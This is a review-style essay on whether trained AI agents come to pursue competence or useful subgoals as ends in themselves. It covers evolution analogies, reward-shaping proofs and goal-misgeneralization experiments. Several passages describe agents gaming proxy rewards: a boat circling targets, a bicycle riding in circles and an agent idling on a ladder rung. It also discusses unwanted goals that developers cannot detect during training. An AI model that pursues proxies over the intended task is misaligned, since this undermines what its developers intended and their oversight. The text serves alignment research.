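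*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, gives the most explicit account of a means becoming an end. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might acquire a curiosity drive because learning is so often useful, or a form of boredom because repetition is often a sign of being stuck. In this account, the AI at first reasons explicitly that it needs information in order to be helpful. The reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes it. The AI then seeks information without thinking about being helpful.

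Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave probabilities of 50, 80 and 50 per cent that goals of this general type would feature prominently in the scenario's AI. The category includes any goal that happened to correlate with reward in training, such as making a score counter go up, so these are not estimates for competence motivation alone. The three forecasters also gave high probabilities to several other kinds of goal. Kokotajlo mentions the objection that generally useful goals are a rather specific choice among all the goals that would fit the training.

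### Whether the steps about people hold

Modest evidence supports the claim that selection favoured competence because it served fitness. Among recent foragers, skilled men tended to have somewhat more children, probably because skill brought them status.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI alignment, objects to treating fitness as a target because selection favours different traits in different conditions. It favours dark moths in one place and pale ones in another, and bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote under some conditions but bacteria that make neither under others. A program learning to play Go, by contrast, is rewarded for winning throughout training, even though the tactics that win may change. If selection never consistently shaped minds towards one goal, people have not strayed from that goal.

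One reply is that a colour spreads among moths where it helps them survive and reproduce, so fitness describes what all these colour changes have in common. Sotala also accepts a weaker form of the argument, in which a motive keeps operating after circumstances change, whatever its original purpose. The argument about competence requires little more than this. But Sotala's objection counts against the stronger claim that an agent's behaviour will depart so far from its original goal that it becomes unrecognisable.

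People may also want the status that competence brings rather than competence itself. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that the desire for status survived the move to modern life remarkably well. The marks of status differ between cultures, yet people recognise them and follow decades-long plans to gain prestige in careers that did not exist when the desire evolved. After criticism, Tyre narrowed the claim, saying that selection did not make people pursue fitness, but that status shows it can instil a desire for something abstract, not just for sensations such as sweetness.

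Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning might inform AI safety, replied that the desire probably grows out of an inborn reward for other people's approval. The reward begins with face-to-face contact and extends to similar situations, such as online forums. Byrnes thinks this works for certain social goals but would not work for arbitrary concepts such as genetic fitness. Other readers objected that "status" may just be a name for whatever people ended up pursuing, in which case they could hardly have failed to pursue it. The same problem arises if "competence" covers every activity people enjoy getting better at.

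dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, tries to avoid the problem by asking two questions. Did selection give people goals that lead to reproduction, and do people still pursue those goals? The blogger takes seven goals from the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, and scores how strongly modern people pursue each one compared with their ancestors. Status gets 10 out of 10, parenting gets 7, and the average is 8.2. The numbers are admittedly invented, but they illustrate how people could remain faithful to their inherited goals while those goals lead to fewer children.

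That list does not include competence. If people mostly pursue skill for status, the argument from evolution implies that trained agents will care about their rank, but an agent that trains without rivals or an audience would have little opportunity to acquire that concern. Infants' smiles when they control a mobile are better evidence of a desire for competence itself, at least for the part that White called effectance.

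Researchers also disagree about how far human motives have departed from fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and concludes that people are an enormous success. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* adds that many people want children enough to go through fertility treatment. A critic in the comments replies that a man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, at little expense, but hardly any men try. The size of the human population suggests that human motives have so far spread genes very well, but the shortage of sperm donors shows that few people aim to do this.

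Competence must have contributed a great deal to the size of the human population, through advances such as farming and medicine. A love of skill could therefore have raised the total number of people while reducing how many children some of them have now. Population records do not show that it has caused even that reduction. There is good evidence that people still want competence, but not that this desire no longer serves fitness.

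### Two ways to map evolution onto training

Even if the claims about people are true, their relevance to trained agents depends on which part of the human case corresponds to training. Writers on the subject use two mappings, sometimes in the same document.

| In the human case | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The designer, who chooses the reward and the learning rule |
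| An inborn taste for competence | An intrinsic goal that training produced | A competence reward that the designer wrote |
| A lifetime of learning | What the finished agent picks up in use | Training |
| The pianist's attachment to his instrument | The finished agent's behaviour in new circumstances | An intrinsic goal that training produced |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the training-as-evolution mapping, and so do Hubinger and colleagues. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends it mathematically. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that improves the score:

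θ(n + 1) = θ(n) + α × dJ/dθ

J is the score, dJ/dθ is how steeply it rises as the parameter θ increases, and α sets the step size. Under a few assumptions, selection changes the average value of a trait in the same way, with fitness in place of J, but it finds the direction much less efficiently, by trying out variants.

However, the formula does not specify what θ is. Selection changes DNA, whereas training changes the network's connections directly. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that selection works on the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules. In machine learning, people choose the equivalents, and gradient descent then does the learning. Byrnes also concludes that evolution mostly designed an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, including its reward function. Quintin Pope, another critic of the evolution analogy, argues that evolution configured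 how people learn, and that their values then develop from their experience.

In the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, a lifetime of learning likewise takes place inside a search for the best reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite that framework when they ask where rewards come from. Rewards come from the engineer in artificial intelligence and ultimately from evolution in animals. Even Kokotajlo, when comparing people with the AI in the scenario, likens natural selection to a company trying out different models and training methods, and learning within a lifetime to training.

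What the human love of mastery is evidence of depends on whether training is compared to evolution or to a person's lifetime. If training corresponds to evolution, the process rewarded having descendants but produced people who wanted mastery. This would be a worrying precedent for a developer who rewards only the final task. If training corresponds to a lifetime, people had an inborn reward for competence and learned to want competence, much as the boxes agent learned to open boxes. On this view, the built-in reward of the man at the keyboard is working normally.

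If training corresponds to a human lifetime, anything that went wrong in the human case is a mismatch between the reward and the purpose it was supposed to serve. Hubinger and colleagues call this a problem of outer alignment, and call a mismatch between the reward and the agent's own goal a problem of inner alignment. By this analogy, a developer who adds a competence reward should worry that it will be too strong, or that it will suit the training environment but not the world. The human case gives much less evidence about whether an agent without such a reward would come to value competence for its own sake.

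The training-as-lifetime mapping fits the genetics and neuroscience better, but it has a serious flaw. People keep their inborn rewards for life, so the man at the keyboard may get a fresh reward every evening. A trained agent usually stops receiving rewards when training ends. If it continues to seek skill afterwards, training must have built that tendency into its policy. Human persistence under a lifelong reward is weak evidence that training will do so.

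Better human evidence would come from motives that people acquire during their lives, such as those of Allport's retired sailor. If training turned a means into an end for an agent, that would be the counterpart of functional autonomy, which nobody has convincingly demonstrated. But secondary rewards fade only because people keep learning. If developers stop adjusting an agent's parameters after release, a motive it acquired in training can't fade this way. An agent could therefore keep a useless motive longer than a person would, even if it were no more likely to acquire one.

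Neither mapping fits language models well. Before any training by reward, they learn to predict large amounts of human writing, much of it by people who love being good at things. Kokotajlo considers whether AIs might absorb goals from such text. A model that wanted to master chess for this reason would have acquired the human motive by imitation, without going through the evolutionary history that produced it in humans.

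### What a reward does to an agent

On either mapping, we can't conclude that an agent wants competence just because it was rewarded for competence. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a trained agent does not optimise for reward. The training algorithm uses reward to change the policy so that some ways of acting become more likely, and the agent may have no representation of the reward. The pianist, for example, wants to play the passage rather than to stimulate the reward areas of his brain.

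*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that animals adapt to the particular environments their ancestors lived in, just as agents adapt to the situations they train in. The fact that people do not try to maximise fitness everywhere is therefore no more surprising than an agent not trying to maximise reward everywhere.

Turner's argument gives less reason to expect that an agent will simply adopt the goal written in its reward function, whether that function rewards competence or something else. An agent rewarded for improving at a hundred tasks might end up with a hundred separate skills, a habit of trying unfamiliar actions, and no interest in improvement. But the argument does not rule out a desire for competence, because that desire would also have earned the agent reward.

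Kokotajlo presents a case for the opposite view. A clever agent that understands its situation will sometimes score lower than it could if it aims at anything other than reward, so training will push it towards aiming at reward. If that process went far enough, the agent would lose its taste for practice wherever practice did not increase its reward. Kokotajlo also gives reasons to doubt that training would go that far. It has a limited number of steps, conflicts between reward and other goals may be rare, and few people are obsessed with their own reward systems, though drug addicts may come close.

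### Ice cream and dogs

Pope also disputes that developers are as limited as natural selection was in correcting unwanted motives. Yudkowsky uses the human taste for ice cream as an example of a motive that no longer serves its function. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a desire for it. Developers who see a model doing something unwanted can penalise that behaviour and continue training.

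Selective breeding may be a better comparison, because breeders choose which traits to favour and the conditions in which animals live. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives the example of dogs, which have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Most modern breeds also hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Developers have further advantages over breeders. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to each example, whereas a breeder must wait for a useful mutation. A language model can also represent a complicated idea such as its developers' intentions, which a genome cannot, although the model could understand those intentions without adopting them.

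Dog breeding is less reassuring about competence drives than about aggression. Shepherds bred border collies to have a strong urge to herd sheep, and pet collies that have never seen a sheep often try to herd children and joggers. The breeders got the trait they selected for, and it persists in homes where it has no use. This is another example of a built-in reward working as installed, and deliberate breeding produced it in only a few centuries.

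*The Standard Analogy* defends the evolution argument, replying that its lesson holds despite the differences between selection and gradient descent. It argues that human motives do not visibly resemble fitness, the standard that produced them, and that a more powerful mind finds more ways to satisfy its motives without meeting that standard. Parental love, for instance, is less closely tied to fitness now that parents have so many other ways of helping their children. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that gradient descent is more efficient, because an efficient process can still produce the wrong goal. It is a weaker answer to Pope, who argues that someone can notice the wrong goal and change it.

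### One species, and whether anyone would notice

Humans are one species, and the move from foraging to modern life happened once. A single case can show that an outcome is possible, which is what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an existence proof, but it is a very poor guide to how often the outcome occurs. People also chose this case after seeing how it turned out.

Evidence from other animals is mixed on whether selection tends to produce a taste for effort and skill. Kea sometimes open empty cups for fun, while cats hardly ever prefer to work for their food. Selection can lead to either outcome, and the difference seems to depend on each species' way of life. If training is at all similar, the tasks and environments that developers choose should matter more than the mere fact that competence was useful. But no other animal has changed its own environment as much as people have, so the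 later part of the human story has no comparison.

Unlike natural selection, developers can observe an agent throughout training, change the reward and start again. But they can correct only what they detect. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing buttons would behave identically there, so developers would have to disconnect the lamp, not just watch for longer, to tell them apart.

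An excessive desire for skill would be easy to miss for the same reason, because practice nearly always increases reward during training. To find it, developers would need situations in which the agent is already good enough and further practice reduces its reward. Training on many such situations might also prevent the problem, since the learned reward function in Zheng and colleagues' work stopped encouraging exploration where it was better to stop.

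## Formal conditions under which a competence reward displaces the task

Developers can check for part of this problem before training, because the reward function determines which policy earns the most. They usually add a competence reward to a task reward to speed up learning, and care only about the task. The competence reward displaces the task if the policy that earns the most combined reward does worse at the task than another policy would. This depends mainly on whether the competence reward runs out and how easily the agent can keep collecting it.

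### Rewards that fade and rewards that do not

Among the systems that Lintunen and colleagues match to the facets of competence, RIDE has a reward that fades with repeated visits, but two others have rewards that do not fade. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") rewards an agent for behaving distinctively enough that a second program can tell which skill it is using. In RIG ("Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals"), the agent sets its own goals and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the current one. In both systems, an agent that has perfected a skill keeps getting the highest possible reward for using it.

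Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, combined a signal that fades with a reward that does not. Their simulated robotic arm learns to reach a point, push a cube, place it somewhere and stack it on another cube. In a tenth of its attempts, the agent tests itself on a skill chosen at random. Its competence C at a skill is its success rate over the last l tests of that skill. Learning progress, which also helped predict people's choices among the monster games, is the change in competence since the previous l tests:

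LP = C(n) − C(n − l)

Here n is the number of tests so far. The probability that the agent practises skill i next is

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ |LP(j)|

where N is the number of skills, the sum covers all of them, and ε is the share of practice that the agent spreads evenly over them.

Suppose there are three skills and ε is 0.1. The agent has mastered reaching, so its progress there is 0. Its success rate has recently risen by 0.20 at pushing and 0.05 at stacking. It practises reaching with probability 0.1/3, or about 0.03. For pushing, the probability is 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.20/0.25, or about 0.75, and for stacking it is about 0.21. Colas and colleagues set ε to 0.4, which would give 0.13, 0.61 and 0.25.

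The agent therefore loses most of its incentive to practise a skill once it has mastered it, though not immediately. The researchers measured competence over windows of 300 episodes, so measured progress falls to zero only after two full windows of mastery. They acknowledge that this delay makes the agent keep practising skills it has already mastered.

The formula uses an absolute value, so getting worse counts as much as getting better. If the agent's success at reaching dropped by 0.20, the probability of practising it would rise from 0.03 to 0.43. In one experiment, the researchers shifted the apparent position of a cube halfway through training. Agents that chose what to practise by learning progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance after about 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random.

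However, the formula only divides practice among the skills and doesn't reduce the total. Gains of 0.002 and 0.0005 give the same probabilities as gains of 0.20 and 0.05. The agent will move on for as long as it has new skills to learn. Once it has learned them all, it will keep practising whichever ones show small fluctuations in success. Like White's effectance, the rule has a stopping point for each activity but not for practice as a whole.

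Learning progress only determines what the CURIOUS agent practises. The reward that trains its policy is 0 when it meets the current goal and −1 when it does not, no matter how often it has succeeded before. This is harmless in CURIOUS because achieving the chosen goals is the whole task. But an agent that could choose its own goals and received a fixed reward for each success would collect the most reward by repeating the quickest goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a similar result in a boat-racing game. The game's designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same few targets without finishing the lap.

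### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with simple numbers in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. By going back and forth for long enough, the agent can earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

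The remedy is to take 3 away for every step in the wrong direction. Going forward and back then costs 2, exactly as it would without any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general for bonuses of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a potential, a number the designer assigns to each situation, such as how close it is to the goal. The agent moves from situation s to s′, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

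The proof relies on cancellation. Moving into a situation adds its potential to the agent's total, and moving out of it subtracts the same amount after discounting. Over an endless life, only the potential of the starting situation remains:

total bonus = −Φ(s₀)

All policies start from the same situation, so the bonus changes their total rewards by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the total also includes the potential of the last situation. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode can end. Otherwise the agent might gain by finishing in a situation with high potential instead of completing the task.

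Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environments, though it may be harmless in the designer's actual environment. The reward for opening boxes in Singh and colleagues' experiment lacks this form because the agent loses no reward when a box closes.

Wiewiora showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent given a potential-based bonus learns in the same way as an agent that receives no bonus but starts with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The bonus is therefore equivalent to a first guess, which experience can correct. If the human taste for competence is a primary reward, a potential-based bonus is a poor model of it, because a primary reward does not depend on what the learner expected at the start.

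### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

Most competence rewards do not fit the 1999 form because they depend on more than the agent's current situation. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such rewards often depend on the agent's entire training history. An arm gripping a cube is in the same situation whether it has stacked one successfully once or a thousand times, so Φ(s) cannot represent its skill.

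Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, solved this by treating the agent's whole history as part of its state. The potential can then measure what the agent has learned, such as its success rate. An agent rewarded for changes in this potential gains when it improves and loses as much when it gets worse by the same amount. Without discounting, the growth equation from Deterding and colleagues, s(t) − s(t−1), has this form.

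The absolute learning progress in CURIOUS counts losses of competence as well as gains. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by 0.20 and then recovers. The signed changes sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to 0.40. If absolute progress were the reward, an agent could collect it by repeatedly forgetting a skill and learning it again. Colas and colleagues avoid this by using absolute progress only to choose what the agent practises.

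Lidayan and colleagues proved two results. The first concerns a system that searches for a good way of learning, much as the outer search in the optimal reward framework looks for a good reward. In such a system, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged in every environment only if it is a difference of potentials over the agent's history. The second concerns the ordinary training of a single agent. If the bonus comes from a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, then after enough training the policy that earns the most with the bonus is arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

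The reason is that a quantity that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually stop rising noticeably. An agent's best success rate so far is an example, since it never falls and cannot exceed 1. A reward for breaking one's own records at a fixed set of skills therefore eventually stops influencing the choice of policy. If developers kept adding skills and the potential counted every record, the potential would have no upper limit and the guarantee would no longer apply.

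Researchers tested the idea on a simulated car in a valley. The car is too weak to drive directly up one slope to the flag, so it must first back up the other to gather speed. It loses 1 point for every step until it arrives, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. When the researchers rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it climbed higher early on but learned to avoid the flag, because arriving ended the bonuses. Using that distance as an ordinary potential left the best policy unchanged but did not help the car learn. Using the greatest distance the car had ever reached, smoothed over time, helped it reach the flag sooner without distracting it later.

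They found a similar contrast with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A bonus for the number of different levers it had tried made the agent explore more, but it still settled on the right lever. When the bonus was instead for variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

Forbes and colleagues describe two other ways to make a competence reward safe in theory. One takes back all the bonuses at the end of each episode, and the other gradually reduces their weight to zero before training ends. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where points are rare and hard to reach, neither method did better than a plain bonus for novelty. Forbes and colleagues' own method, which alters a bonus only when that bonus would change which action is best for the task, did better than the plain bonus. But it has to rely on the agent's own estimates of future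 reward, which may be wrong.

### When a small reward for the means is enough

Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward for a useful step can ruin the best policy. Their example has three states. In state 1, the agent gets 0 per step and can stay or try to move to state 2, which succeeds with probability ε. State 2 is useful only as a means of reaching state 3. The agent gets −1 there and can stay or move on. State 3 is the goal and gives a reward of M, after which the agent always returns to state 1. A policy's score is its average reward per step over the long run.

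An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 1/ε steps in state 1 on each round, then one step in each of the other states. It earns M − 1 per round, so its average is

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the developers replace the −1 in state 2 with a proxy reward of 1 to encourage progress. Under the proxy, always moving on earns 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, whereas staying in state 2 forever earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay, which earns a true average of −1 per step, the worst possible.

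| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a round | 102 steps | 17 steps |
| True average if the agent always moves on | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Proxy average if the agent always moves on | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Proxy average if the agent stays in state 2 | 1 | 1 |
| True average under the best policy for the proxy | −1 | 1.12 |
| Proxy reward in state 2 above which staying is best | 0.20 | 1.25 |

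A proxy reward just above 0.20 is enough to keep the agent in state 2 when the chance is 1 in 100, even though the goal is worth about a hundred times as much. At 1 in 15, the same reward does no harm because the agent can return to the goal often enough.

A reward for the means would be less dangerous here if it faded. If the reward of 1 were divided by the square root of the number of visits, as RIDE's is, it would fall below 0.20 at the 26th visit, and the agent would then have no lasting reason to stay.

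The general theorem uses a more precise idea of confusing means with ends. The value of a state, V(s), measures how much reward the agent can expect to collect from there on under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. State 2 has a high value despite its negative reward, because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, equal

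(1 − β) × r(s) + β × V(s)

where r is the true reward and β is the degree of confusion. In the example with ε = 0.01, a proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and about 0.06 would be enough to make staying best. They prove that, however small β is, the best policy for the proxy will stay in state 2 if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a β of 0.1, their proof covers every case in which M exceeds 900 and ε is below 1 in 30.

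A reward of this kind can arise without anyone writing it. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. A person who prefers the clip in which the agent gets closer to the goal is judging by value, but the usual method assumes the person is judging by the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with a simple kind of comparison and unlimited data, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In their three-state example, the agent then stays in state 2 whenever M is slightly above 1, even if ε is 1 in 15. Similarly, evaluators who approve of practice because they expect it to pay off later could unintentionally train a reward for practice itself.

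Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with a reward function learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, but on the rung the agent could keep collecting the learned reward indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the goal is very rewarding but the agent can seldom reach it, and a useful step towards it is easy to repeat but brings little true reward. Practice often fits this description. An agent that designs medicines might succeed once a year but could solve a practice problem every minute. If its developers rewarded it for each practice problem it solved, it might get the most reward by never trying to design a medicine.

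The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real reward functions combine reward and value so neatly. A later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective in a complex environment ends in catastrophe. Under those conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from great competence. That result concerns flawed objectives in general, whether or not they reward competence.

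### The best policy and the trained agent

These theorems compare the best policies for different rewards, but training may not find the best policy. An agent that never stays in state 2 for long may not discover how much proxy reward it could earn there. Conversely, a bonus that is safe in theory can slow training so much that the agent never learns the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while in current systems both the agent and the information that guides it change during training.

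Limited learners, such as Singh and colleagues' boxes agent, can also benefit from bonuses that the theorems do not cover, so a designer who used only potential-based bonuses would rule out some rewards that help such agents.

An agent that has found the best policy may still have any of several intrinsic goals. A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged but can alter what the agent tries early in training, and therefore which habits it forms. The theorems do not show whether those habits would lead it to pursue skill in situations unlike its training. An agent that stays in state 2 might want to be in that state, or might have learned not to move when it is there, and neither would amount to wanting competence.

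## Experiments on agents trained with competence rewards or useful subgoals

Researchers test what a trained agent pursues by putting it where a step that was useful in training no longer leads to the goal, and watching whether it still takes that step. The step is usually collecting an object or reaching a place, so these experiments are better evidence about whether training can turn a means into an end than about whether competence can become such an end.

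### Keys without chests

Matthew Barnett suggested one such test in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. When it touches a key, the key goes into an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If it then touches a chest, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent receives a reward for opening a chest but not for collecting a key.

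The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The agent, a neural network that saw only the current screen, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory, leaving a chest unopened. A detour for a useless key reduced its reward only slightly, because each step of delay lowered the value of a reward by a thousandth. A detour of 50 steps took about 5 per cent off the value of a chest, while an agent stuck at the inventory got no reward for the unopened chest.

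Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour and show that the agent earned much less in the key-rich mazes than in training. They do not count the surplus keys it took, so the strength of the tendency is unclear.

The key-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues is the closest artificial parallel to a person who pursues a means after it has stopped being useful. Singh and colleagues' agent kept opening boxes because its designers had rewarded it for doing so. Langosco and colleagues rewarded only the end, but training produced an agent that behaved as if it valued the means. They compare this to evolution, which favoured having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys were more frequent than rewards in training and reliably accompanied them.

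The agent kept collecting keys after it had enough, even where they had no use. But it was hoarding objects, not practising a skill, and nothing suggests that it valued becoming better at finding keys.

### Telling a goal from a habit

The agent might have had keys as a goal, or it might just have had a habit of turning towards them. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell these apart. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then

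P(goal | path) = p_goal(path) / (p_goal(path) + p_rule(path))

The researchers tested this method on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. One set of paths led efficiently to where the goal used to be. These paths were roughly eight million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal than if it was following a rule, so the method correctly classified them as pursuit of a wrong goal. Another set imitated an agent that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere. The method gave those a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes too large for more complicated environments, and the researchers did not apply it to the key collector.

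Another of their experiments shows that an agent may not have a single goal. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward. The researchers then made the wall passable. The predicting part gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had been, but the agent ran past them and through the wall all 114 times it reached the wall, so its actions did not follow its own predictions of reward.

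### How many counterexamples training needs

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent's overvaluing of keys was harder to correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game so that ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and varied the share of levels that had 10 keys and 3 chests instead. With standard training, the agent overvalued keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels had more keys than chests.

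They prove that a small share of levels with surplus keys may have no effect. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and a share α of the levels have surplus keys. An agent that plays ordinary levels perfectly but earns nothing in the others falls short of the best average by at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average, the trained agent may still hoard keys.

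Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A second program looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret where keys are plentiful, so the program keeps training it on those levels. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked even if only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys.

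In practice, developers rarely know the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest score the agent had achieved in a level. In keys and chests, the flexible version then did worse than standard training. Chests were so scarce in the levels with surplus keys that the agent seldom got a high score there by luck, so the program underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score.

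These results partly support Pope's argument that developers can correct unwanted motives in a way that natural selection could not. Developers can add training situations in which a means stops being useful. To correct excessive practice this way, though, they would need to know how well an agent could have done by practising less.

### A language model and a useless key

Language models may become attached to keys without any training on keys and chests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it a text map of a grid, explained the symbols, and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

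They first checked that the model was competent at this. It chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as expected, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They then added a key. In one grid the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. In another they removed the door and left the key. A third had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them.

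| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Moves that were optimal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. This is weak evidence of a strong attraction, because fewer than 3 moves in 100 were non-optimal and some wrong moves would have gone towards the key by chance. The grid with two routes provides better evidence. A model unaffected by the key should have picked it up at most about half the time, but this one did so in two-thirds of the runs. The key did little harm, since the success rate was only about four percentage points lower than without it.

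Some of the language model's wrong moves may have come from an inaccurate internal map. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to read the positions of the model, the goal and the walls from the language model's internal activity. On ordinary grids without keys, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the recovered map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but represented the grid inaccurately. The figure may overstate this, because a random move in an open grid has a fair chance of being right on any map. It was 88 per cent on fairly open grids but only 37 per cent in mazes, where fewer moves can be right.

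GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to the key has a different origin from that of the 2021 maze agent. The model received no reward in these grids, and its parameters stayed fixed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress this association. If so, a language model could similarly learn a habit of practising or improving things from human writing about those activities. Such a habit would be evidence about human writing more than about how rewards affect an agent.

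### Whether an earlier goal survives later training

Developers usually train language models in several stages with different objectives. A goal from an early stage might remain when a later stage rewards something else, or it might disappear, as expected of a secondary reward.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports tests of 108 agents in small mazes. An agent received 1 point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red diamond, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one object only. The other 96 began as copies of these 12 and trained for another 3 million steps on a second object, which in a few cases was the same as the first. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached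 first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although no training had rewarded consistency between unfamiliar objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score to predict which of two objects the agent would choose, as chess ratings predict which player will win. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs that had a clear favourite.

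Agents continued to favour the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second goal that had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agents' preference for that feature, and they learned less about the new one.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this could happen. Let the value of an object be the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both features of the current goal by equal amounts until the goal's value v reaches a target T, so each feature gains

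(T − v) / 2

Let T be 2 and every feature start at 0. An agent trains on a red diamond, then on either a black cross or a red cross.

| Feature | After the red diamond | After a black cross as well | After a red cross instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training on the black cross doesn't affect red or diamond, so the agent values a red diamond as much as before. The red cross is already worth 1 when its training begins, because it is red. It needs only 1 more to reach the target, so the cross shape gains half as much as it would have otherwise.

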